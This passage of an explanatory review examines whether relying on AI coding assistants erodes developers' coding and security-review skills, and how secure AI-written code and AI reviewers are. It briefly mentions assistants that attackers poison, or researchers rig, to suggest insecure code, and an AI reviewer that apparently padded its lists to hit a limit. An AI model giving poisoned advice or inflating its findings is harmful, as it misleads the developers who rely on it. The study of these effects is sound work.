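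Mori worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies. The Norwegian paper suggests that the results differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If so, AI makes doctors worse at working without it, but the effect wears off once they stop using it. That would be more reassuring for people who can take a break from AI than for those who use it every day.

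The Norwegian result is also weaker than it looks. AI didn't improve the experienced doctors' results, so they may have paid little attention to it, and a tool they ignore is unlikely to erode their skills. The confidence interval for this group is also consistent with a fall from 28% to about 23%.

A Japanese study is harder to reconcile with the idea of a temporary effect. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, tracked one hospital for three years after it installed AI in half of its examination rooms, so examinations with and without AI continued side by side, as in Poland. Across 4,712 colonoscopies, detection without AI didn't decline. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas continued to improve, and the others stayed about the same. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), points out that some of the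 researchers had developed the AI system and that the study covered a single hospital. Three more years of experience could also have hidden some loss of skill.

Together, the three studies suggest that experienced doctors are unlikely to suffer a large, lasting loss of skill, at least when they continue to do many examinations without AI. Developers who delegate most of their code to AI don't get that regular practice. AI in colonoscopy only marks suspicious areas on the screen, and the doctor still does the whole examination, so it is more like a scanner that highlights suspicious lines of code than an agent that writes the program.

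### Accountants after their software was gone

Accountants at an IT service firm had been in a position more like that of a developer with an agent. For more than a decade, software had done the accounting for the firm's fixed assets, such as equipment and other long-term property. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes how the managers' decision to discontinue the software disrupted employees' daily work and revealed a loss of skill that had been hidden while it was running. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026), a *Nature* news article, reports that the accountants had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

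The accounting case is a better match for programming than flying or colonoscopy, because accountants also apply rules and procedures to records, and the automation did the whole job for years. But it is a single case, and one of the researchers recalls in Aalto University's *Researchers warn that skill erosion caused by AI could have a devastating* that they learned of it when an employee mentioned that the software was gone and that its removal had exposed the problem. The accountants' skills had therefore already failed when the researchers found the firm, and there was no earlier test of what they could do. The case shows that this kind of loss can happen, but not how often. Firms where accountants coped well after losing their software would be much less likely to attract a study.

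In a later paper, *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues tried to explain why nobody had noticed the loss of skill. They argue that relying on automation makes workers and their employers complacent. Workers then pay less attention to what the system is doing, do less to maintain their own competence and check its output less carefully. As they lose skill, they rely on the system more. Workers and managers may not recognise the problem while the system works.

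If this also happens in programming, the model's assumption about review can't be a fixed number. A developer who has just stopped writing database queries by hand may get useful practice from reading the assistant's, because she still compares them with what she would have written. After some years of approving queries without incident, she may read them less closely and get less practice from each one. Her skill would then fade slowly at first and faster later, whereas in the formula the largest loss comes in the first year.

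### Two years of developers' keystrokes

The longest record for developers comes from JetBrains, which makes programming editors. In *Evolving with AI*, Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed its logs from October 2022 to October 2024. They compared 400 people who used the company's AI assistant at least once a month from April 2024 with 400 who never used it.

In the logs, AI users typed more over time, whereas the decay hypothesis assumes that they write less code by hand. Each month, they typed on average 587 more characters than the month before, compared with 75 more for non-users. Over two years, that adds up to roughly 14,000 more characters a month than at the start. AI users also deleted more over time, which suggests that some of the extra typing went into reworking code. How often they started debugging sessions didn't change significantly, while non-users started slightly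 fewer.

If the amount of practice maintains a skill, these AI users had plenty. But Sergeyuk and colleagues measured activity, and someone can type a great deal without making any decisions about security. The AI users were also more active in general, and their work may have been growing anyway. Some of the "non-users" could have been using ChatGPT in a browser or another company's assistant.

The main limitation is that the logs end before agents became common, at a time when assistants mostly completed lines and answered questions in a chat. By 2026, developers in JetBrains' own survey said that agents wrote nearly half of their code outright. The typing trend may well have reversed since the logs ended, and newer logs could show whether it has.

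### What developers reported six months apart

In October 2024 and again in April 2025, Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, surveyed professional engineers who used AI, and 95 answered both times. In the second survey, 82% of respondents said they spent less time writing code when they used an assistant, and 2% said they spent more.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the logs, because a developer can spend less time writing code for each feature and still type more overall if she builds more features. The surveys also recorded developers' impressions, which can be wrong. In a separate survey by Sergeyuk and colleagues, half of the 62 respondents thought AI hadn't changed how often they edited their code, whereas the logs of other developers showed AI users' deletions rising steadily.

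Reviewing more code could make up for writing less. Engineers who answered both surveys rated their time reviewing code at 2.9 in the first and 3.2 in the second, on a scale where 3 means "about the same". They rated their time testing at 2.5 and then 2.8. Neither change was statistically significant by itself. The overall balance did shift significantly from creating code to verifying it, but these engineers didn't report that large amounts of review had replaced the writing they gave up.

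Vella and Blincoe think the usual categories miss part of developers' work. They propose the term "supervisory engineering work" for directing an assistant, evaluating its output and correcting its mistakes. A developer who rejects a suggestion halfway through a task may not think of that as reviewing code, even though it takes judgement. Whether she gets much security practice from it would depend on why she rejects suggestions. One participant listed "is it secure" among the questions that now take up more time, while another said they had been much more cautious with the tools six months earlier.

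The questionnaires also asked for participants' opinions on their skill development and confidence, but the paper doesn't report the answers. Neither Vella and Blincoe nor Sergeyuk and colleagues tested what people could still do without the assistant. None of the studies covered here tested experienced developers without AI both before and after a long period of using it. Vella and Blincoe's review of earlier research found that even the studies that went beyond a single session or survey either stopped after a few weeks or months or didn't track how the same people's experience changed.

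Reports on deskilling sometimes treat studies of learning as evidence that people lose skills they already have. According to the summary at the top of Lenharo's article, studies show that relying on AI "degrades the abilities of physicians and software engineers". But the only study of software engineers the article describes is Shen and Tamkin's experiment with the Trio library, which tested how well people learned something new.

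### An experienced engineer fails a coding test

Some developers are convinced that they have lost skills. Malouf (2026), a software engineer at a large technology company, has been coding for more than ten years and now hands much of the work to an agent. In *Stack Underflow*, an essay in the magazine *The New Atlantis*, Malouf describes taking a coding test, partly for fun and partly to see whether the ability was still there. The problem was simple, and Malouf could have explained the solution to someone else, but couldn't write it and gave up. Malouf mentions being unable to build a tree in Java, a basic data structure in which each item links to the items below it.

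Malouf compares the lost ability to withered muscles, but in the terms of the pilot studies, writing a tree from memory is a cognitive skill, because it requires recalling a procedure in the right order. The 1971 experiment suggests that such skills fade quickly. Malouf still understood the solution, which also fits the idea that broad concepts outlast the steps needed to apply them.

Malouf tried to do something and failed, which is more informative than the memories of Bappy's participants, who mostly described how their habits had changed. But this is one attempt by one person, with no earlier score for comparison. Even before AI, a working programmer could go years without building a tree by hand, because programming languages come with ready-made versions of the common ones, so an engineer who had never used an assistant might also have struggled without revising first.

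The test also reveals little about security. An agent can write the tree, and Malouf may still understand enough to check it. An equivalent security test would give Malouf an unfamiliar 400-line change containing an unsafe query, with no hint that anything was wrong. The ability to write queries from memory might not predict whether someone would spot it.

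## How well human review catches what the assistant gets wrong

For developers who delegate, spotting a flaw in someone else's code is a more important skill than writing a tree from memory, as Malouf tried to do, because review is often the last time a person looks at the code before release. Most of the developers who built the profile endpoint in Bappy's study missed its flaw, but they were checking code they had just requested, and nobody had told them to look for security problems. Better evidence comes from experiments in which researchers put known vulnerabilities into code and count how many people find them.

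### Hits, misses and false alarms

Flagging a vulnerable change is a hit, letting one through is a miss, and flagging a safe change is a false alarm. The detection rate depends only on hits and misses, but whether a reviewer's flags are worth following up also depends on how common vulnerabilities are.

Suppose a team makes 1,000 changes and 2% of them are vulnerable. The reviewer catches 60% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. That gives her 12 hits among the 20 vulnerable changes and 49 false alarms among the 980 safe ones:

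12 / (12 + 49) ≈ 0.20

About one flag in five is right. Then the team gets a better assistant, and only 0.2% of changes are vulnerable. If the reviewer works exactly as before, she catches 1.2 of the two vulnerable changes on average and wrongly flags about 50 of the other 998:

1.2 / (1.2 + 49.9) ≈ 0.023

The software is now much safer, since 0.8 vulnerable changes get through instead of 8, but the reviewer's job is more discouraging. She has to bother her colleagues with 42 false alarms for every real problem she finds, which gives her a good reason to stop looking.

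### Why reviewers miss rare flaws more often

When people search images for something, such as a weapon in an X-ray of luggage, they miss it more often if it seldom appears. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. Some of it may be a reasonable adjustment, which signal detection theory can illustrate. In this theory, every change arouses some level of suspicion in the reviewer. Vulnerable changes usually arouse more than safe ones, but the two overlap, so she has to choose a threshold and flag whatever exceeds it. To minimise the total cost of her mistakes, she should flag a change when

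likelihood ratio > (safe changes / vulnerable changes) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

The likelihood ratio is the rate at which vulnerable changes arouse that level of suspicion, divided by the rate at which safe ones do. In the example, the number of safe changes per vulnerable one rises from 49 to 499, so the reviewer should require evidence about ten times as strong before flagging a change.

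If her suspicion follows two bell curves of equal width, one for safe changes and one for vulnerable ones, and her old threshold was the best one given how she weighs misses against false alarms, the new best threshold lowers her detection rate from 60% to 17% and her false alarm rate from 5% to 0.2%. About 1.7 vulnerable changes now get through, which is twice as many as if she had kept the old threshold but far fewer than the original 8.

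In this calculation, the reviewer's ability to tell safe code from vulnerable code does not change, but her detection rate falls by more than two thirds. Someone who tracked only that rate might conclude that she had lost her skill.

Bainbridge described automation complacency in operators of reliable equipment. A complacent code reviewer doesn't read closely enough to become suspicious. Checking a reliable tool less often can be sensible, but a sensible reviewer would save her effort for the code where a mistake could do the most damage. The participants Bappy and colleagues observed didn't seem to do this, since they trusted routine and security-critical code to a similar degree.

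### How well reviewers did before AI

Manual security review was unreliable long before developers had AI assistants. The Berkeley dissertation *Towards Evidence-Based Assessment of Factors Contributing to the Introduction and Detection* describes a 2013 experiment in which researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application for security. Nobody found all seven known vulnerabilities, which included SQL injection and cross-site scripting. Some reviewers did much better than others, but neither experience nor education predicted how well they did. Reviewers who reported more real vulnerabilities also reported more false ones, so some of the apparently better reviewers may just have flagged more.

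These 30 people knew they were looking for security flaws, whereas developers reviewing a colleague's change usually look for all sorts of problems. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) interviewed 10 professional developers and surveyed 182 practitioners about code review, and most didn't at first mention security as something they focus on.

*Why Don’t Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021) tested what code reviewers notice unprompted. It gave 146 people about 140 lines of Java for managing employees' holidays. For 80 of them, the code contained an SQL injection flaw, and 52 (65%) found it. The other 66 got a version that let an employee buy a negative number of holidays and receive money for them, and only 14 (21%) noticed. Both flaws come from failing to check what the user enters, but SQL injection is a textbook attack, while a reviewer has to work out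 for herself that someone could enter a negative number of holidays.

The researchers then warned everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind. Of the 80 people who had missed theirs, 20 now found it and 60 still didn't.

*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) tested the effect of such prompting more directly by randomly assigning 150 people to different instructions before they reviewed 160 lines of code for registering users on a website. The code hashed passwords with MD5 and, if the database returned an error, wrote the user's email address and password data to a log file.

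| Instruction | People | Found the log leak | Found MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security issues | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| Look for security issues, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| Look for security issues, with a 7-item checklist tailored to the code | 41 | 46% | 68% |

(The paper gives the last figure as 61%, but 28 of 41 people is 68%.)

Asking people to focus on security tripled the share who found at least one of the two flaws, from 24% (8 of 33) to 72% (84 of 117). That is a large effect for one simple request. The eightfold increase in likelihood reported in the abstract is a ratio of odds. The checklists added no significant benefit, even though both had items that pointed to the flaws.

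The researchers assigned the instructions at random, so the groups should have been about equally skilled. Many reviewers evidently could find these flaws but weren't looking for them. More than half of the people told to look for security issues still missed the log leak, and most of those who missed MD5 said they didn't know enough, so skill and knowledge mattered too.

Both of Braz's experiments probably overestimate how well reviewers catch vulnerabilities at work. Each participant reviewed a single change that always contained a vulnerability, so none of them had to stay alert through hundreds of safe changes. An instruction to look for security problems may also lose its effect once people have heard it every day for a year.

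### Reviewing code from an AI assistant

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that evidence is limited on whether reviewers judge AI-written and human-written changes differently when deciding what to approve. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), 32 people reviewed code that researchers had either labelled as AI-generated or left unlabelled. Reviewers took longer over the labelled code but examined it no more closely.

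Other research that Burelli and colleagues summarise is mixed. In one study, developers accepted an AI's suggestions with less scrutiny than a human partner's. In another, developers who knew that code came from AI did better at validating it, but found the work more mentally demanding. Labels on AI-written code will also become less useful as agents write more of the code, because reviewers can't use a warning that applies to nearly every change to decide where to look.

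*Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers' Security Behavior* (Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini, 2025) describes the most relevant experiment on security. The researchers asked 76 freelance developers to store passwords. In three of the four conditions, the developers had an assistant resembling ChatGPT that the researchers had rigged to suggest MD5, an insecure choice. The experiment tested whether security prompts, warnings about insecure AI suggestions, and official password guidelines changed what the developers did with this advice.

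All three improved participants' security awareness, and Bappy and colleagues report that the prompts and guidelines also reduced the use of insecure code. But 32% of the people notified that the assistant's recommendation was insecure still accepted a weak suggestion. They mistakenly thought it was secure, and many were confident about it.

A warning can make a developer look again, but it doesn't help if she still thinks MD5 is fine. This fits Braz's 2022 experiment, in which 39% of the people told only to look for security issues missed MD5. Those people were reviewing code, so the result isn't directly comparable with the figure for developers writing code with an assistant. A more specific warning that named MD5 and recommended bcrypt might work better, but whoever writes it would have to know about the flaw already.

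The experiment can show how people respond to bad advice but not how often a real assistant gives it, because the assistant was rigged. The same applies to an experiment on poisoned assistants, which attackers have manipulated to suggest insecure code. According to Yardim and colleagues, developers whose assistant generated code were more likely to include insecure code than those who used a completion tool or no tool.

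Developers who distrust AI don't necessarily check its code. Yardim's participants worried that AI's answers about security might be outdated or contain vulnerabilities, but they still frequently pasted in its code.

### More code for the same reviewers

Even a careful reviewer needs time, and assistants can reduce the time available for each line by increasing the amount of code to review. Suppose a team changes 8,000 lines of code a week, and its five developers each spend eight hours reviewing them. That gives them 18 seconds a line. If assistants triple the team's output to 24,000 lines and review hours stay the same, that falls to 6 seconds. To get back to 18 seconds, each developer would have to spend 24 hours a week reviewing.

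A shorter review probably reduces the chance of finding some flaws more than others. In Braz's 2022 experiment, people who took longer over the review were more likely to find the log leak, but not significantly more likely to find MD5. MD5 appears by name in the code, so a reviewer who knows about it can spot it quickly. To find the log leak, she has to work out what data ends up in the error message. A hurried reviewer may therefore still catch well-known mistakes but miss flaws like the one in the profile endpoint, where she has to trace a value to its source. However, participants chose how long to spend, so those who took longer may simply have been more conscientious.

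Many developers say the extra code is already making reviews worse. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort through blog posts and Reddit threads, then built a theory of how AI affects review. In these accounts, reviewers with too much to read look less closely and lose motivation. They are also less careful with code that looks polished, and nobody can tell them why the assistant wrote it that way. One writer said an engineer is "skimming, not reading" when reviewing 200 AI-generated changes in a sprint, which typically lasts two weeks.

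The articles give the opinions of people who chose to write about the subject, and some may be advertising or written by AI. Agarwal and colleagues present their theory as a set of claims to test.

In *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026), one developer complains of being "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code", and another describes a remedy in which reviewers refuse any change of 500 lines or more. Small changes are easier to follow, but 24,000 lines still take a long time to read when split into 48 changes. Developers could also submit evidence with their code, such as test logs or a record of the reasons behind it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) calls for research on which kinds of evidence help, since some may only give reviewers more uncertainty to resolve. Glas and colleagues warn that the volume of AI code can overwhelm manual review, which is one reason teams are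 turning to AI reviewers.

Using public records from GitHub, a site where developers share and review code, Agarwal and colleagues found that in mid-2025, more than half of the agent-written changes that projects accepted had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen to about 14%, much the same as for human-written changes. However, in 40.1% of cases, the only person who examined an agent's change was the developer who had asked for it. The comparable figure for human-written changes was 21.5%.

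Agarwal and colleagues contrast the fall in unreviewed changes with a study by Yu and colleagues, in which individual reviewers approved more AI-written changes over time and commented on them less. Projects may now review more of their agents' work while each reviewer has grown less careful. Reviewers might also approve more because the agents have improved. Counts of approvals and comments aren't enough to tell whether reviewers have become less careful, because they don't measure how many flaws reviewers missed.

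### Whether reviewers need to keep writing code

Some writers in Agarwal's collection think review will deteriorate even if people have enough time for it, because reviewing depends on skills that developers build by writing code. One asks, "How can you review what you do not yet know how to build?" Agarwal and colleagues offer the testable proposition that developers who spend less time coding lose coding skill, which makes them worse at reviewing. Shallow reviews would then make the problem worse by giving reviewers less practice and the code's authors less useful feedback.

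The argument is plausible. A developer who has written login code by hand may be more likely to question `data["user_id"]` in the profile endpoint. Braz's experiments also provide some support. In the 2022 experiment, people who said they actively considered vulnerabilities while coding were more likely to find the log leak. Each step up the questionnaire's scale multiplied the odds by about 2.3 (e^0.815), after adjustment for the instructions and other factors. The 2021 experiment also linked security awareness while coding to finding flaws.

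That evidence concerns whether people habitually think about attackers, though, rather than how much code they write. In the 2022 study, how often people programmed had no significant effect on whether they found either flaw. But 130 of the 150 participants programmed at least once a week, so the study had too few people who had mostly stopped writing code to show that writing it is irrelevant. Participants also rated their own habits after the researchers had revealed the flaws, so those who had missed them may have rated themselves more harshly.

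The 2013 experiment counts somewhat against the argument, since developers with more experience weren't better at finding vulnerabilities. But 30 people are too few to rule out a moderate benefit, and having written code for many years is different from still writing it. Researchers still need to compare experienced developers who stopped writing code at least a year ago with similar developers who kept writing it, having both groups review the same code without AI. Neither Braz's experiments nor the 2013 one made that comparison.

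Less worried people can argue that reviewing is a separate skill that developers can practise directly. In the 2022 experiment, the only uninstructed participant who found the log leak worked at a bank that sends its staff warning emails about sensitive data in logs. The participant seems to have learned what to look for from those emails, without having to write the code. How often people reviewed code also affected whether they found the flaw in the 2021 experiment, but the 2022 experiment found no such effect.

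Practice works better with feedback, and ordinary review provides little, because a reviewer rarely learns about the flaws she missed. Airports deal with a similar problem by inserting images of fake weapons into X-rays of real luggage and telling screeners which ones they missed. A software team could plant vulnerabilities in some of the changes it sends for review, tell the reviewer which ones she missed, and remove them before release. If the team in the earlier example planted flaws in 18 of its safe changes, 20 of the 1,000 would be vulnerable again, and about one in five of the reviewer's flags would be right. The planted flaws would need to resemble the ones assistants produce, or she might only get better at spotting planted flaws.

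Such training seems most promising for experienced developers, who already know how the code should work and mainly need to stay alert and keep their knowledge current. Newcomers may find it much harder to learn to review code without having written much themselves. The question about reviewing what you "do not yet know how to build" is about newcomers, and it supports the formation hypothesis more than the decay hypothesis.

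## Whether AI security tools make the human skill unnecessary

Planting flaws to keep reviewers alert only makes sense if software teams continue to need human reviewers. Programmers have handed a skill to a machine before. Many early programmers wrote assembly language, in which each instruction corresponds closely to one processor step. Compilers now produce those instructions from languages that are easier to write. Few programmers could still write them by hand, and hardly anyone thinks this matters.

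Developers' security skill could become unnecessary in the same way if AI did better than people, even if it still made mistakes. People often miss security problems. Most of the freelancers in the password experiments left passwords unprotected unless someone asked for protection, and most reviewers in Braz's 2021 experiment overlooked the negative holidays. If AI writes safer code than developers and finds more of the remaining flaws, developers could lose most of their security skill while their users become safer.

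### Where the comparison with compilers breaks down

A correct compiler produces machine code that does what the language specification says the source code means. If the source code lets people edit only their own profiles, so does the machine code, and if that check is missing, the compiler doesn't add it. A programmer who has forgotten assembly language still decides what her program allows, even though she can no longer write the instructions by hand. But a developer who asks an assistant for a profile feature without saying who can edit each profile leaves that decision to the assistant.

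Compilers cause trouble too where the specification is silent. In C, a programmer might try to catch a number that has grown too large for its memory:

```c
if (x + 100 < x) return -1;
```

The compiler may delete this check. The C standard doesn't define what happens when a signed integer overflows, so the compiler may assume that it never does. A programmer who doesn't know this rule can read the line many times without seeing the problem, because the sum can be smaller than `x` only if it has overflowed, which makes the check look sensible.

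Compilers are also more predictable than AI models. In *Securing AI-Generated Code*, Surikov (2026) had four Claude models write and then repair code for the same 26 prompts ten times, and scored each result as a pass, a partial success or a failure. On average, only about 81% of the runs for a given prompt received that prompt's most common score.

Still, some unstated requirements are easy to guess. An experienced engineer would assume that strangers shouldn't edit each other's profiles, and an assistant can learn the same convention. But it can't learn from general knowledge whether managers at a particular company may read their staff's medical notes.

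The benchmark by Wu and colleagues roughly tests how much the missing requirements matter. Agents produced working, secure code in 34.3% of attempts when the danger was a memory error, 18.3% when it was a missing or faulty access check, and 2.4% when it was that an attacker could make the server fetch an address it shouldn't. One would expect this order if unstated policies are the main difficulty. But agents also failed about two thirds of the time on memory errors, which nobody wants in any program.

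In one of these tasks, Kimi-K3 had to rebuild a feature that imports uploaded files. It used a file reader that lets the uploader decide which kinds of object the program creates, which is a well-known way to attack Java software. Kimi-K3 wrote 33 checks of its own, and its code passed all 14 functional tests but failed all four security tests. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol used the safe version of the same reader. Avoiding this kind of mistake didn't depend on a company policy, so a better model can fix it without the user's help.

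### How secure current models' code is

Models have become much better at writing code that works, but security has lagged behind. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a July study of four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on 200 tasks. They solved 83% to 95% of the tasks, compared with 44% to 61% for an earlier generation. Only 24% to 36% of their answers both worked and avoided the flaw the task was about. In November, Endor Labs' *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass* reported that the newest Claude Fable model was no better on security than the previous version. Endor Labs had removed 63 solutions because the model reproduced the real project's fix from its training data. Checkmarx, which funded the July study, and Endor Labs both sell security products, so they benefit from bad results.

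Scores like these don't show that AI is less careful than people. Wu and colleagues built their tasks from 150 real vulnerabilities, which human developers presumably introduced. Those developers would have scored zero for security on these tasks, compared with 25.1% for the best agent, but the comparison is unfair to them because the researchers chose tasks that somebody had got wrong.

Everyday code contains fewer obvious flaws than benchmark code. For *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, Schreiber and Tippe (2025) scanned 7,703 GitHub files whose comments credited an AI tool and found no identifiable vulnerability in 87.9% of them. The files date from February 2024 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about current models. A scanner would also miss many flaws like the one in the profile endpoint.

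The longest-running series of tests comes from Veracode (2026), a company that sells code scanners. In October, its average pass rate reached 62%, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol sharing first place at 73%. The average in July had been 56%, according to Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, who went through the results by type of flaw:

| Flaw | Pass rate in July | Pass rate in October |
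|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | 87% | 87.4% |
| SQL injection | 83% | 83.7% |
| Cross-site scripting | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | 12% | 12.6% |

In log injection, a user's text gets into a log file unfiltered and can, for example, create fake entries. A developer can prevent SQL injection by using the same safe function every time, but preventing log injection requires following the user's text through the program to see where it ends up. Models do well on the first kind of problem and badly on the second. Even 83.7% means about one failure in six, far more than people would accept from a compiler.

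Vonk also noticed that the four categories average about 50%, not 62%, and that Veracode doesn't explain the difference. A small rise in one of the four categories can't account for the six-point improvement. Part of the improvement may come from adding newer models, since the July test covered 11 models and the October test covered 18.

### Whether people write safer code

The most direct comparison comes from Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* They collected 787,562 functions that people had written for open-source projects, had AI models write the same functions from their descriptions, and ran a scanner over both. In Python and Java, the models, which are now old, produced more vulnerable functions than people did. In C, the scanner found 13,565 serious problems in the human code, compared with 5,941 to 11,491 for the models. Most of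 these were buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory it has reserved.

The researchers then gave 600 of the harder tasks to Claude Opus 4.8, which came out in May 2026. The table gives the share of functions with at least one security finding and with at least one serious one:

| Language | Any, human | Any, Claude | Serious, human | Serious, Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
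| Python | 15.5% | 28.0% | 1.5% | 7.5% |
| Java | 12.5% | 16.0% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| C | 40.0% | 46.5% | 15.0% | 14.0% |

Overall, Claude's code had findings on 30.2% of tasks and the human code on 22.7%. The difference was clear in Python, borderline in C and not significant in Java.

This comparison favours people in two ways. The researchers selected tasks on which earlier AI models had done badly. They also compared Claude's first attempt, written from a short description, with functions from published projects, where other developers may have reviewed and corrected the code for years. On the other hand, the scanner didn't check whether Claude's functions worked, and it can't recognise most missing permission checks. Improta and colleagues therefore don't show that AI writes safer code than people. But if AI's first drafts are close to people's finished work, they may well be safer than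 an average developer's first drafts. The experiments comparing developers with and without assistants are compatible with that, and most found little difference.

### From spelling mistakes to critical flaws

AI is improving faster at finding vulnerabilities than at avoiding them. In 2025, one prominent AI reviewer was still nearly useless for security. In *GitHub's Copilot Code Review*, Amro and Alalfi (2025) tested a preview of Copilot's automatic review on seven sets of software with known vulnerabilities. It made fewer than 20 comments in total, mostly about spelling and style. In 1,011 files of WebGoat, a deliberately vulnerable program used to teach web security, it pointed out only one typing error.

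The researchers submitted whole programs at once, which are harder to review than a normal change. The result also depended on which Copilot feature they used, since the chat feature found vulnerabilities in a settings file that the automatic review had skipped as unsupported.

By May 2026, AI had become a serious tool for vulnerability research. *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about as good at finding vulnerabilities as Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Anyone could use GPT-5.5, so this ability was no longer limited to a few organisations.

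In October, researchers using OpenAI and Google models found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (2026) describes the fixes released on 21 October. Few pieces of software have had their code read by more people than PHP, so this discovery is better evidence for the counterargument than any benchmark score. However, it doesn't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many flaws the same audits missed.

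After a flaw is found, someone still has to repair it without causing another. In Surikov's experiment, one AI model reviewed the code and the model that had written it made the repairs. This reduced the number of scanner findings by 42% on average, or by 57% when the repairing model also received the scanners' findings. The 57% probably overstates the improvement, because the same two scanners supplied the findings and measured the result. Between 15% and 22% of repair attempts introduced at least one new type of finding.

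A model can find flaws in code that it or a similar model has just written. The likely reason, given in *SoK*, a review of research on secure code generation (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2026), is that models often recognise a security principle but fail to apply it when writing code. The developers in Bappy's study had much the same problem. A model told to look for flaws at least has no other task to do at the same time.

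### What a machine-checked proof leaves out

A mathematical proof can rule out a whole type of flaw that even a very good reviewer might miss. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports that Anthropic and a partner, Theorem, had Claude write proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, which are packages of code that other programs use. Claude had to fix bugs in some of the libraries first. A separate program can check every step of such a proof, so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning. This work used to be extremely slow; verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

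One of the proofs concerns a library for RISC-V, a family of computer chips. It shows that certain test programs built from the library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. That is much stronger than ordinary testing, which tries only some inputs. But the proof covers only programs that do one thing at a time, and a program without memory errors can still give one user another user's data.

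A proof can also be correct and still miss a vulnerability. Suppose Claude proved that no input to the profile endpoint from Bappy's study can change the SQL command, and that each request changes only the profile whose number it contains. Both claims are true of the vulnerable version, which lets a sender change another user's profile by entering that user's number. The proof would expose this flaw only if someone had thought to require that the number match the logged-in user.

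Proofs of this kind come closest to justifying the compiler comparison. Memory safety has a precise definition that applies to any program, so AI can do nearly all of the work. For access rules, someone who knows the program's purpose has to provide the definition or at least confirm it.

### When two checks miss the same flaws

A team that doesn't fully trust one AI tool can add a second. Suppose each tool misses 20% of vulnerabilities. If their misses are unrelated, only 4% of vulnerabilities get past both (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). If they miss exactly the same flaws, 20% still get through and the second tool has added nothing. In general, the share that both miss is

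0.04 + 0.16 × r

where r is the correlation between their misses, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. With r at 0.5, for example, 12% get through.

A mediocre human reviewer can be a better second check on an AI tool than another, more accurate tool if the two tools tend to miss the same vulnerabilities. Suppose each tool finds 80% of vulnerabilities and the reviewer finds only 40%, but her misses are independent of the tools'. She and one tool together miss 12% (0.2 × 0.6). The two tools together also miss 12% if their misses have a correlation of 0.5, and they miss more if the correlation is higher. The reviewer loses this advantage if she has learned what a vulnerability looks like mainly from AI and so overlooks the same things.

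Wu's data suggest that models share weaknesses when they write code. All six agents failed to produce working, secure code on 252 of the 450 tasks, compared with about 107 if their failures had been unrelated. The correlation between the failures of the two best agents, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, is about 0.4. If two reviewing tools each missed 20% of vulnerabilities with the same correlation, both would miss about 10%. That is much better than one tool alone, but more than twice the 4% expected if their misses were unrelated.

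Kahn and Hastings (2026), in *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, report even more overlap, but their evidence is weaker. They found 17 types of flaw in nine scripts from ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini, and nine of the types appeared in code from all three. The only reviewer was another AI tool, which they asked to list at most five problems per script. It reported exactly five every time, which suggests that it was listing problems to reach the limit.

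AI models that look for security flaws can differ widely in what they find. Mitchell (2026) reports in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* that the security vendor Echo had Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 search the same three open-source projects. Of the 121 distinct potential issues they found, 100 were found by only one model, 20 by two, and one by all three.

That looks like good news for teams that use several tools, but it also suggests that each tool misses a great deal. Biologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some twice and seeing how many they recognise, and the same reasoning works here. If there were 288 issues and each model had an independent one-in-six chance of finding each of them, one would expect 100 issues found by one model, 20 by two and about one by all three. That is almost exactly what Echo reported. In that case, about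 167 issues would have escaped all three models:

288 × (5/6)³ ≈ 167

This estimate is very rough. Some of the 121 may not be real vulnerabilities, which would make the overlap look too small. If some issues are hard for every model to find, the number missed is probably higher than estimated. Running one model three times might also have turned up different issues each time, so the lack of overlap doesn't prove that the models have different blind spots.

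### What people would still have to do

Even if AI becomes as dependable as a compiler, someone still has to decide what each user is allowed to do. Assistants could make this much easier by asking the developer. Wu's agents couldn't ask, because the researchers had switched off the tools for consulting a person. A developer who sees the question "May administrators edit other people's profiles?" no longer has to think of it herself. But she has to understand what she is agreeing to, and if an assistant asks forty such questions a day, she may start approving its suggestions without reading them.

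People would also still do part of threat modelling, which means working out who might attack a system, what they want and how they could get it. AI is already useful for listing known kinds of attack, and it helped a participant in Bappy's study who hadn't considered that a server could be flooded with traffic. It is less likely to know that a dating site's users include people hiding from a violent former partner, or that a supplier still has an old password. Someone who accepts the compiler comparison can agree with this but reply that such knowledge is about the business rather than code, so developers won't lose it by delegating.

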